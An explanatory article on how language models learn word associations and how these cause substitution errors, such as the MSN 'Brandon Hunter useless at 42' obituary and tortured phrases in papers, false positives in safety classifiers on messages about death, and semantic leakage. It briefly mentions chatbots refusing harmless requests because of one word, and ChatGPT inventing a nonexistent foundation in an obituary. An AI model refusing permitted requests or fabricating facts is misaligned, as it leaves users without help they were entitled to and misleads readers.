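# Word association in language models: wrong substitutions, false positives on sensitive words, and their effect on users

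## How language models learn word associations, and two ways they go wrong

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Phone keyboards, translators, chatbots and many safety filters use such models. To predict well, a model has to learn which words tend to appear together, and these links are called word associations. They can cause errors with words for death, illness and loss. Suppose a bereaved person writes, "My husband is dead and I don't know how to tell the children." A paraphrasing tool might change "dead" to "lifeless". A messaging app might suggest that the friend who receives the message reply "Sounds good!" Or a safety system might treat the message as a sign of violence or suicide because it contains the word "dead", and show a warning instead of the advice the writer had hoped for.

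An unfitting word or a cheerful reply is an error in the system's output. Using a related word instead of the right one, as with "lifeless" here, is a substitution error. The warning is an error in how the system classifies its input. It mistook a harmless message for a dangerous one, which is a false positive. Both kinds of error result from how models learn about words.

### From neighbouring words to numbers

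Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other in text. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) begin with the simplest way to measure it, which is to count the words that appear within four words to the left or right of each word in a large collection of text. In their counts from Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" appears near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. Some researchers also give nearer words more weight. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a window of 16 words and weights each word by 16 divided by its distance, so an immediate neighbour counts sixteen times as much as a word at the window's edge.

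Counting neighbours is based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea linguists put forward in the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but sees ongchoi described as leafy, sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will correctly guess that it is a green vegetable similar to spinach.

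A word's row of counts is a list of numbers, and a list of numbers that represents a word is an embedding. Rows of raw counts are unwieldy, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary and zeros in most places. Programs such as word2vec, a software package from 2013, therefore learn much shorter lists, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Word2vec begins with random numbers for each word. It then takes a pair of real neighbours from the text, say "apricot" and "jam", along with a few words drawn at random, say "matrix" and "Tolstoy". It estimates the probability that a word c is a true neighbour of a word w as

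P(c is a neighbour of w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

where c·w, the dot product, is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. After each estimate the program shifts the numbers a little, so that "apricot" and "jam" get a higher dot product and "apricot" and "matrix" a lower one. Over a large body of text, words with similar neighbours drift towards similar numbers.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when one pictures each list as an arrow in space:

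cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|) = Σ vᵢwᵢ / (√Σ vᵢ² × √Σ wᵢ²)

A plain dot product would make frequent words look close to everything because their counts are large everywhere, so the cosine divides by the two lengths. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Raw counts are never negative, so their cosines range from 0 to 1. Using only the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

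Two words can be close in this space without being good replacements for each other. Jurafsky and Martin separate similarity, as between "cat" and "dog", from relatedness, as between "coffee" and "cup", which share almost no features but appear in the same everyday event. The width of the window affects which of these an embedding captures. Narrow windows tend to group words with the same grammatical role, while wide ones tend to group words from the same topic. Neither width guarantees that close words can replace each other. For example, "dead" and "alive" have the same grammatical role after "my husband is" and belong to the same topic, but they have opposite meanings.

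### Predicting the next word

Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, learn their embeddings in the course of a different task. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might follow. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most common words are single tokens.)

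Training uses the same task. The model predicts the next word of a real text. The training program then compares the prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable next time. Over billions of words, both the predictions and the embeddings improve. The model can learn from sentences about widows that a widow has lost a spouse, so nobody has to enter that fact by hand.

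A model that has had only this training tends to continue a text when it should respond to it. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on GPT, OpenAI's family of models. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model produced "The small dog crossed the road." This is a plausible continuation but useless as an answer. Developers now train models further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on people's or models' judgements of which of two responses is better. This changes which continuations are probable, but the model still predicts one token at a time, so its reply to the bereaved writer depends on which words its training has made probable after a message like hers.

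### One vector for a word, or one for each use

Word2vec gives each word a single fixed embedding, whatever the sentence. The standard example of the trouble this causes is "bank". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a bank where someone withdraws money with the river bank where a swimmer sits: a fixed embedding has to serve for both and ends up as a blend. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), which draws on a model by Sanjeev Arora and collaborators, puts the blend into a formula. The fixed vector is approximately an average of the vectors that the separate senses would have, each weighted by how common that sense is:

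v(bank) ≈ p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … , where p₁ + p₂ + … = 1

"Dead" can describe a battery, a phone line or a street, or a person in a crime report, a history book or someone's family. A fixed vector for "dead" mixes all these uses in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and it is the same whether the word describes a car battery or someone's husband.

Current models use a type of neural network called the transformer. It too begins by looking up one stored vector for each token. Each layer then uses a mechanism called attention to combine that vector with information from the surrounding tokens, so the vector comes to depend on context. By the end, "dead" can have quite different vectors in "my husband is dead" and "the battery is dead".

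The type of model determines which surrounding words a vector can reflect. In a decoder, the type behind chatbots such as Claude and GPT, each word's vector can draw only on that word and the ones before it. In the bereaved person's message, the vector for "dead" can reflect "My husband is" but not the later words about telling the children. Those words have their own vectors, and the model can use all of the message's vectors when it predicts its reply. In an encoder, which developers often use to sort texts into categories, each vector can draw on the words on both sides.

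Co-occurrence still matters in transformers. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces structure in the representations of both transformers and older word embeddings to patterns in co-occurrence. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), however, argues that co-occurrence alone cannot explain how models come to connect words with the surroundings they describe. Even so, a model that can represent a word in context still starts from associations, and the context may not be enough to correct them.

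### The systems concerned

Several everyday tools depend on these associations. A phone keyboard suggests the next word or corrects the current one, often from a short stretch of text. Email and messaging apps suggest a few short replies to a message, and chatbots write whole answers. Paraphrasing tools look for other words with the same meaning, so they are especially prone to confuse a related word with an equivalent one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their chapter on large language models, describe translation systems as encoder-decoders, which take in a text in one language and generate it in another.

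Other systems check text for sensitive content. The crudest is a blocklist, a fixed list of words that a system will not suggest, accept or learn from. A more flexible one is a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category such as "self-harm", usually with a score. A chatbot's model can also classify a text if it is given the text followed by an unfinished statement about its category. The result comes from comparing the probabilities of the possible answers as the next word. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a small separate model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner with sources of help appears on the screen. Users may think the banner comes from the chatbot, but Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* attributes it to the detection system.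 A message about a death can therefore get a kind answer from the chatbot and an unwanted alert from a separate program at the same time.

### Sensitive words, scores and thresholds

A sensitive word is one that a system handles with special caution because it often appears in harmful or painful contexts. Likely examples are "suicide", "kill" and "dead". Emotionally loaded words are those that carry strong feeling for the person writing or reading them. Researchers have rated words by the feeling they carry. In a table that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "heartbreak" scores 2.5 for pleasantness and "music" scores 7.7. These ratings don't account for who is using the word. For a recent widow, "husband" or the name of a hospital may hurt more than "dead", though no designer would list "husband" as a sensitive word. A researcher who types "suicide" repeatedly for work may feel very little.

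A classifier can work without word lists by giving each text a score, commonly between 0 and 1. The system acts if the score passes a chosen threshold. The table shows the two ways a classifier can be right and the two ways it can be wrong when its task is to find messages from people at risk of suicide. The example sentences are invented, and the columns give the writer's real situation, which the classifier cannot observe directly.

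| | Writer is at risk of suicide | Writer is not at risk of suicide |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier raises an alarm** | True positive: "Since my husband died I have been planning to end my own life." | False positive: "My husband is dead and I don't know how to tell the children." |
| **Classifier raises no alarm** | False negative: "The papers are in order and I'll be with my husband again on Sunday." | True negative: "My husband died last spring. How do I close his bank account?" |

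A system that relied on single words would get both examples wrong, because the false negative contains no sensitive word and the true negative contains "died". Even the full wording does not always show whether someone is at risk. The person who wrote about telling the children could also be at risk without saying so.

Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on what the category covers. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for outside developers who use the company's classifier, defines the category "violence" as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. Read literally, that definition could cover a plain statement that someone has died. A flag on such a message would fit the definition but would not indicate danger. The guide has a separate category for messages in which the speaker expresses an intention to self-harm. It advises developers to use the scores as signals for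 their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

Raising a classifier's threshold generally produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of a course on machine learning, illustrates this with a spam filter. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, the filter removes both with a threshold of 0.5, but only the first with a threshold of 0.95. The midpoint of 0.5 is not necessarily the best threshold, particularly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when the classifier is looking for something rare. If one message in 10,000 came from a person in danger, a classifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless messages would still raise about a hundred false alarms for every person in danger.

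Anthropic tells users that it would rather offer support when nobody needs it than miss someone who could use it, and that they can dismiss a banner that does not apply to them. This choice is defensible when a missed warning could lead to a death and a false alarm only produces a banner, but it is harder to defend when a false alarm ends the conversation.

### When context should overrule an association

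Training models without word associations would not solve these problems, because models need associations to work. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers by predicting the last word of a sentence that lists them. The same training can teach it to connect professors only with men if "The professor said that" is repeatedly followed by "he". The model also learns the link between "dead" and mourning this way, and without that link a chatbot could not give the bereaved writer a decent answer.

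The model errs when it follows a word association that the context should have overruled. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who, when asked how they are, answers "Not too bad actually." "Bad" is associated with unpleasant things, but the answer is mildly cheerful. Similarly, "dead" is often associated with violence in text, but the rest of the message about the husband is about a parent who needs help with a hard conversation. A system makes the same error if it responds to "dead" and neglects the rest of the sentence. On a larger scale, one word can affect unrelated parts of an output (semantic leakage) or cause a chatbot to turn down a harmless request (a false refusal).

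Sometimes, though, the system doesn't receive the context. "I just want to be with him" is alarming if the writer's husband has died, but ordinary if he is in hospital and visiting hours are over. A classifier that scores each message without the earlier ones cannot tell these cases apart, however well it represents words in context.

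## When a related word takes the place of the right one

A paraphrasing tool that changes "My husband is dead" to "My husband is lifeless" makes a substitution error, because English speakers call a body or a planet lifeless but don't announce a death that way. "My husband has died" would fit. "My husband is alive" would be a far worse substitution because it reverses the meaning, even though "alive" is one of the words most closely related to "dead".

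Tools make these errors when they treat words used in similar contexts as having the same meaning. Opposites are used in similar contexts, and so are words that share only one of their senses.

### Opposites and double meanings

*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which describes a way to build a large collection of Turkish word pairs, illustrates the problem with opposites by comparing "the water is hot" with "the water is cold", which differ only in the last word. Similarly, both "dead" and "alive" can follow "my husband is".

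A word with several senses shares different contexts with different groups of words. *When Does Language Transfer Help?* (2025), a study of how models detect euphemisms in different languages, contrasts "his dad passed on", where the phrase means "died", with "he passed on the information to his boss". A tool that processes only the word "passed" cannot tell whether it means "died" or "handed".

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a double meaning can lead to the wrong word. Suppose that in a small collection of text, "dead", "useless" and "deceased" appear near four other words this many times:

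| | battery | phone | funeral | family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dead** | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| **useless** | 30 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| **deceased** | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The cosine similarity of each candidate with "dead" is then

cos(dead, useless) = (40×30 + 30×30 + 20×0 + 10×5) / (√3000 × √1825) ≈ 2150 / 2340 ≈ 0.92

cos(dead, deceased) = (40×0 + 30×0 + 20×30 + 10×30) / (√3000 × √1800) ≈ 900 / 2324 ≈ 0.39

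A naive tool that replaces a word with its nearest neighbour picks "useless", whether the sentence is about a phone or a husband. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a tool that required a cosine above 0.9 would still accept "useless" and would reject "deceased". *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Tosun and Ezerceli, 2026) reports the same difficulty in real embeddings, where raising the threshold often fails to keep opposites out of groups of synonyms.

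The arithmetic gives a sensible answer for batteries but a wrong one for people, because a single row of counts covers both senses of "dead". Suppose all the counts beside "battery" and "phone" come from the sense "not working", and all those beside "funeral" and "family" come from the sense "no longer living". The second sense then has its own row, (0, 0, 20, 10). Its cosine is about 0.95 with "deceased" and about 0.05 with "useless", so the same tool would correctly return "deceased".

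### Counter-fitting

Researchers tried to fix the problem of opposites well before the current chatbots. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, started from GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made embeddings in which the nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". They were working on conversational systems for finding restaurants, which fail badly if they confuse requests for cheap restaurants with requests for expensive ones.

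Their method, counter-fitting, takes finished embeddings and moves them with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms (opposites). It looks for new positions that make the sum of three costs as small as possible:

- Antonym cost = Σ max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)), over all listed pairs of antonyms
- Synonym cost = Σ d(u′, w′), over all listed pairs of synonyms
- Preservation cost = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)), over all pairs that were close together at the start

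Here u and w are the original embeddings of two words, u′ and w′ are the new ones, and d is the distance between two embeddings, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The antonym penalty pushes the embeddings of opposites apart until they are at right angles, and the synonym penalty pulls those of synonyms together. The preservation penalty discourages separating words that began within a distance of 0.2 of each other, so the embeddings keep most of what they had captured from text.

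The procedure used 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms, and took less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning alone. The embeddings' correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of embeddings. On average, an individual person's ranking correlated with the overall human ranking at 0.78. One list of antonyms alone raised GloVe's correlation to 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the list of synonyms alone.

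After the treatment, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the nearest neighbours of "expensive". But the neighbours of "British" now included "London" and "BBC", which are related to it but could hardly replace it in a sentence.

Counter-fitting would push "alive" away from "dead", but it would do little to separate "useless" from "dead". Those two words are not opposites, so the antonym cost doesn't apply. They are only 0.08 apart in the invented example, so the preservation cost would tend to keep them close. A synonym list that paired "dead" with "deceased" would bring those two closer, but the tool might then describe a phone as deceased, because counter-fitting still leaves each word with one embedding for all its senses.

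Counter-fitting moves the words in a listed pair without regard to how they relate to other words. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor, Attract-Repel, that takes those relations into account. Both methods need ready-made lists, which are scarcer in some languages than in others. Tosun and Ezerceli instead trained a classifier for Turkish on 843,000 labelled pairs to separate synonyms, antonyms and words that merely belong to the same category. It scored 90% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and gives the three classes equal weight. They also had to stop chains of plausible associations from joining words that are not synonyms, as when "hot" leads to "spicy", then "pain", then "depression".

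### "Brandon Hunter useless at 42"

The best-known substitution error involving a death appeared in September 2023, when MSN, Microsoft's news site, carried an obituary with the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Hunter, a former Boston Celtics and Orlando Magic basketball player, had died unexpectedly that week. According to the text, he had "handed away" and "performed in 67 video games".

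In *Microsoft Publishes Garbled AI Article Calling Tragically Deceased NBA Player "Useless"*, Tangermann traced the obituary to a supposed sports publication called Race Track, which credited its articles to an anonymous "Editor". Race Track's profile on MSN linked to a car magazine whose "About Us" page contained only placeholder text. Other Race Track articles changed the broadcaster Joy Taylor's name to "Pleasure Taylor" and a hospital's "Medical Center" to "Medical Heart". In 2020, MSN had dismissed the journalists who vetted its content. MSN removed the obituary after the complaints, and Microsoft said the accuracy of its partners' content was important to the company.

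The obituary was a disguised copy. Tangermann matched it to a report by the celebrity news site TMZ. But Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*, an opinion piece by the journalism professor Charles Seife, found a closer match on TalkBasket.net, a small basketball site. That article was headlined "Brandon Hunter dead at 42", and some of its sentences match the MSN version almost word for word. The table compares some of the wording. The original wording given for "handed away" is a guess, and "forward" comes from TMZ.

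| Original wording | Wording on MSN | Where the replacement would make sense |
|---|---|---|
| dead | useless | a dead battery |
| passed away | handed away | passing someone a plate |
| games | video games | games on a console |
| points | factors | points to consider in a decision |
| pick | decide | picking one of several options |
| forward | ahead | moving forward |
| as | because | "as it was raining" |

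Every replacement is close to some use of the original word, but not to its use in the obituary. "Useless" caused outrage because it sounded like a judgment of a man who had just died, but the software had replaced "dead" in the same way as "points" and "forward".

Early reports blamed AI for the article. Tangermann called it "seemingly AI-generated", and some readers complained that AI should not write obituaries. Despite its headline, Windows Central's *Microsoft News (MSN) published a garbled AI-generated article* reported that readers were unsure whether the cause was AI or a translation error combined with plagiarism. The Independent's *AI article announcing former NBA player’s death brands him ‘useless’* pointed out that Microsoft had not confirmed that AI wrote the piece.

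Seife argued that the program was probably an "article spinner", a much older kind of software that disguises copied text by replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus. MSN declined to answer his questions, so nobody outside the company has identified the program, but the wording supports his explanation. The copy keeps the order of the original sentences and replaces words one at a time, even inside names. A large language model chooses words that fit the preceding text, so it would be very unlikely to produce "because the 56th general decide" in an account of a basketball draft.

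When Seife asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for an obituary of Hunter, the result was grammatical but praised a Brandon Hunter Foundation that does not seem to exist. He then found the same foundation in an obituary on what appeared to be a news site. According to that obituary, the foundation gave children "the hazard to be successful", where "hazard" presumably replaced "chance". Someone may have run a chatbot's text through a spinner, which would explain both the invented foundation and the wrong word.

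If Seife is right, the obituary is not direct evidence about language models. The invented calculation above shows how a tool based on embeddings could choose "useless", but a thesaurus that lists "useless" under "dead" would give the same result without any counting. Both methods go wrong because they look for a replacement for the word without using the sentence around it.

### Tortured phrases

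Scientific papers contain thousands of similar errors. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave that name to odd expressions that replace established terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise", and "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a statistical method. *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025) lists examples from medical papers, including "bosom peril" for "breast cancer", "kidney disappointment" for "kidney failure" and "lactose bigotry" for "lactose intolerance". "Disappointment" and "bigotry" can be synonyms for "failure" and "intolerance" in other sentences, just as "useless" can be for "dead".

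These phrases usually come from people who copy someone else's text and use a paraphrasing tool to hide the copying from plagiarism checks. Cabanac and colleagues reproduced the phrases in their list by entering the correct terms into Spinbot, a free article spinner. When they entered the proverb "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" several times, one run returned it unchanged and another produced "The way to hellfire is cleared with honest goals."

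At first the three researchers also suspected advanced language models. They took 389 abstracts that one computing journal had accepted within 30 days and ran them through a detector for text written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Of these abstracts, 81% scored at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of about 139,000 abstracts from the same publisher. But 36% of a sample of Chinese abstracts that the researchers had translated with Google Translate also scored at least 0.9, and one passage of obvious nonsense about football robots scored only 0.015. The detector showed that the journal's abstracts were unusual, but not what kind of software had produced them.

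Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* describes a 2022 paper on heart disease that used "cardiovascular breakdown" for "heart failure" and "dreariness" where "morbidity" would be usual. The publisher, Sage, retracted the paper and linked such phrases to a large language model. Cabanac objected that they come from spinners, which are programs that reword text, and that he and his colleagues had been unable to reproduce them with large language models. The paper had also appeared months before ChatGPT was released. Sage then corrected its retraction notice.

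Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches about 130 million publications for known tortured phrases. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the screener's list contained 6,545 phrases in early 2025. The screener had flagged 18,582 documents, of which publishers had retracted only about 2,900. By mid-2026, its *Frequently Asked Questions* page named Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley among the publishers that use the screener or its list.

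The overall frequency of tortured phrases is uncertain, because a search finds only phrases that someone has already listed. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) instead examined a sample of 101 papers in one area of software research and found tortured phrases in two, which puts the rate in that area somewhere between 0.2% and 7%.

The search also produces false positives, since an unusual phrase may be correct. Social scientists use both "internal war" and "civil war", but Clausse, Badalova and colleagues at first took the former for a tortured version of the latter. They also looked for names that no longer match their abbreviations, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". They applied this method to a collection of social science documents and checked 5,048 of the results by hand. Most were false positives, many of them foreign names translated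 into English but still paired with their original abbreviations.

To limit such mistakes, the main screener generally flags an article only if it contains at least five tortured phrases, or one that is unmistakable. Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* states that this rule flags 3% of the articles that have at least one match. The rule works for long articles, but a condolence message is too short to contain five errors, and one may be enough to hurt the reader.

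### Errors that look similar but have other causes

Not every wrong statement about a death is a substitution error. In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of Karnataka, India, posted a tribute in Kannada to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". Orie's *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death* reports that the translation went on to say he had "paid his last respects".

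The system correctly translated the Kannada expression as "passed away", without substituting a related word, but attached it to the wrong person. Kannada normally puts a description such as "who passed away yesterday" before the noun it describes, which may explain why the system connected the phrase to the chief minister's name. The system also seems to have treated the full stop in "B. Saroja Devi" as the end of a sentence. Meta has not confirmed either explanation. PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* attributes the error to the company's AI translation model without further detail.

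Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem, but accounts of the result differ. Republic World's *Meta's Auto-Translation 'Kills' Siddaramaiah, CM Flags Issue Publicly, Zuckerberg's Company Apologises* (2025) quotes a corrected version in which the chief minister pays his respects to the actress. Orie quotes a version from the same day in which the actress "who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects". Both accounts may be accurate, because Orie was describing the Instagram post and Republic World a Facebook post. The new Instagram version named the right person as dead but had her paying the respects. The system was still confusing who had done what, an error that better synonyms for "passed away" would not have corrected in either version.

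In February 2025, some iPhone users found that when they said "racist" to Apple's dictation software, the screen briefly showed "Trump" before the correct word appeared. Apple told the Associated Press, in *Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch* (2025), that its speech recognition models can display words with some "phonetic overlap", meaning similar sounds, and that other words containing an "r" had triggered the same error. Apple's explanation concerns sound, though one might suspect a learned association because the two words often occur together in political news and commentary.

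The evidence for this explanation is mixed. 9to5Mac's *Apple blames ‘phonetic overlap’ for iOS dictation replacing ‘racist’ with ‘Trump’* lists "rampant" and "rampage" among the other affected words. Both sound more like "Trump" than "racist" does, and neither is obviously related to the name in meaning, which supports Apple's account. But similar sounds do not explain why the software showed that name when so many other words contain an "r". John Burkey, a former member of Apple's Siri team, doubted that Apple's AI data had caused the error and suspected that someone had planted it as a prank. The Associated Press could not reproduce the error on the day Apple began to release a fix, and Apple has published no technical account that would settle the matter.

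### What current models still get wrong

Current chatbots are much less likely than an article spinner to write "useless at 42", because they represent words in context. Cabanac tried to reproduce tortured phrases with large language models and failed, which supports this, but the test was informal and did not focus on words for death.

Embeddings still confuse related words. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared older embeddings with those of large language models, using pairs of sentences that differed in a single word. Replacing a word with its opposite should have changed a sentence's embedding greatly, but none of the models clearly showed this effect, possibly because the sentences shared almost all their other words, as "My husband is dead" and "My husband is alive" do.

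*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) helps explain how a model can write sensibly despite this. Cosine similarity failed to separate opposites from synonyms in the models tested. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to recognise the relation between two words. The probes identified opposites even in small models, and almost perfectly in Llama, a family of models from Meta. They identified synonyms reliably only in the large models.

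So these models encode that "dead" and "alive" are opposites, but a simple comparison of the two words' embeddings does not reveal it. A chatbot can use that information when it writes, but a search engine or synonym finder that only compares embeddings by cosine similarity may still confuse the two words, even if the embeddings come from a recent model.

The Siddaramaiah case shows that translation remains a weak point for at least some languages, but it is a single case. None of the studies described here measured how often current models make mistakes when they paraphrase or translate words for death. Current models' errors may also be harder to notice. A reader can tell at once that "handed away" is wrong, but could not tell from the wording of ChatGPT's obituary that the foundation was invented.

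Even a correct synonym can be the wrong word for the writer. A paraphrasing tool that changes "My husband is dead" to "My husband has passed on" keeps the meaning but replaces a blunt word with a euphemism. Some bereaved people might welcome the change, but others might have chosen "dead" on purpose. *When Does Language Transfer Help?* notes that native speakers may disagree about whether a given phrase is a euphemism, so a list of acceptable synonyms is not enough to determine which word is right.

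## When one word colours the rest of the text

A substitution error changes one word, but a word in a user's message can also affect unrelated parts of the output. Given the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". The sentence is grammatical and could be true, but there is no reason to think that people who like yellow drive school buses.

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and defined it as the "undue influence of semantic features from words in the prompt" on the text a model generates. The influence is "undue" when the generated text and the prompt, which is the text the model receives, are more closely related in meaning than one would expect in natural text.

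A word can influence a model's answer through a meaning it doesn't have in the prompt. One prompt described a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak and hurt herself a day later. When asked which part of her body she had injured, GPT-4o chose her ankle. To give an invented example, "I'm dead tired, suggest a film" might similarly produce a list of films about funerals.

### How the test works

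Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts and matched each with a control prompt. In one pair, the control prompt is "His favorite food is" and the test prompt is "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". They call the added idea, here "koalas", the concept. A model completes both prompts, and a separate program measures how similar each completion is to the concept. GPT-4o completed the test prompt with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat. If it had completed the control prompt with "pizza", the test completion would be closer to "koalas", and the pair would count as leakage.

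Each pair gets a score:

- 1 if similarity(concept, test completion) > similarity(concept, control completion)
- 0 if similarity(concept, test completion) < similarity(concept, control completion)
- 0.5 if the two similarities are equal

The Leak-Rate is the average of these scores, as a percentage. If the concept had no effect, each completion would be equally likely to be the closer one, and the Leak-Rate would be about 50%.

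Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama family, at four settings of randomness. They measured similarity with BERTScore, SentenceBERT and OpenAI's own embeddings. Every score was above 50%, ranging from 61.2% to 85.5%. Scores varied with the measure used. GPT-4o, for example, scored 76.9% with BERTScore, 70.4% with SentenceBERT and 85.0% with OpenAI's embeddings. Llama models with further training to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without it. The researchers suspect that this training rewards specific answers over bland ones, but they did not test the idea.

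A Leak-Rate is not the share of outputs that contain leakage, because half the pairs would score as leakage by luck. Suppose that in a share f of the pairs the concept always pulls the completion closer, and that in the rest it does nothing. Then

Leak-Rate = f + (1 − f) / 2, so f = 2 × Leak-Rate − 1

On that simple assumption, GPT-4o's score of 76.9% means that the concept leaked in about 54% of the pairs. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a completion that is slightly closer to "koalas" counts as much as one about eucalyptus leaves.

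To check the programs, two native English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study judged which completion was more related to the concept, or chose "neither". Their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7% for the largest Llama 3 model, somewhat below the programs' 71.2% to 77.3%. The two people agreed fairly well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68) but less well with BERTScore (0.39). The effect is therefore real, but a program's result for a single pair is not very reliable.

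The effect also appears in languages other than English and in longer answers. Human judges found Leak-Rates of 70.6% to 78.4% for GPT-4o with prompts in Chinese, in Hebrew, and in a mix of either with English. When the researchers asked it for a story about a child named Coral, it set the story in a seaside town with shells, crabs and dolphins. Someone who wanted a recipe for a blue pan got one for blueberry pancakes.

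### From one person to another

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether the koala answer was a clumsy guess that a man who likes koalas might eat what they eat. In its prompt "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", a different person likes koalas, and there is no information about Michael.

The study used 246 prompts in three versions. The second sentence either referred to the same person with a pronoun, repeated the person's name, or, in the "name-inconsistent" version, was about someone else. The nine models tested were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Leakage stayed well above 50% for all nine in the name-inconsistent version, and four of them leaked more there than when both sentences were about the same person. The presence of the word "koalas" is therefore enough to affect what a model says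 about Michael's dinner, even if the model is not building up a picture of Michael.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether stereotypes spread in the same way. They collected 124 stereotypically male or female concepts, such as a hardware store and a cosmetics store, and put each into two kinds of sentence. In the direct kind, a person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store." In the indirect kind, the concept is only part of the surroundings, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." They then asked the models for the person's likely gender. After a neutral sentence about walking down the street, the models answered "female" 14.2% of the time. When the person walked past something stereotypically female, that rose to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, the indirect sentences shifted the answers 73% as much as the direct ones.

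For four models without instruction training, the researchers could also read the probabilities of the next word. They calculated

shift = log(P(female) / P(male)) with the concept − log(P(female) / P(male)) with the control

where P(female) is the total probability of words such as "she", and P(male) that of words such as "he". They reversed the sign for male concepts, so that a positive number always means a move towards the stereotype. The average was 0.81 for direct sentences and 0.66 for indirect ones. A shift of 0.66 roughly doubles the odds of the stereotyped gender.

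These prompts make a model guess from almost no information, and few users would write prompts like them. The control sentences also differ from the others in more than the concept. Even gender-neutral places moved the models towards "she" in the indirect condition, by 0.11 to 0.23, but that is too little to explain an average of 0.66. The finding matters for messages about loss because people often mention someone else's bereavement. If someone writes "My neighbour was widowed last month" and then asks for help with an invitation to a street party, the death could affect the tone of the invitation. Chen and colleagues did not test such a case.

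The mechanism is still uncertain. Psychologists have long known that people recognise a word faster after a related one, an effect called semantic priming. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) recounts a similar result from 2020, in which putting "airplane" before "I want to become a" made Google's model BERT give "pilot" a higher probability. Models also tend to give higher probabilities to words whose embeddings resemble those of the words around them. But this is a correlation, and the paper found no direct evidence that similarity causes the predictions. Paired prompts can show that adding "koalas" changes the answer, but they don't identify the process inside the model that changes it.

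### Model size and attempts to suppress a word

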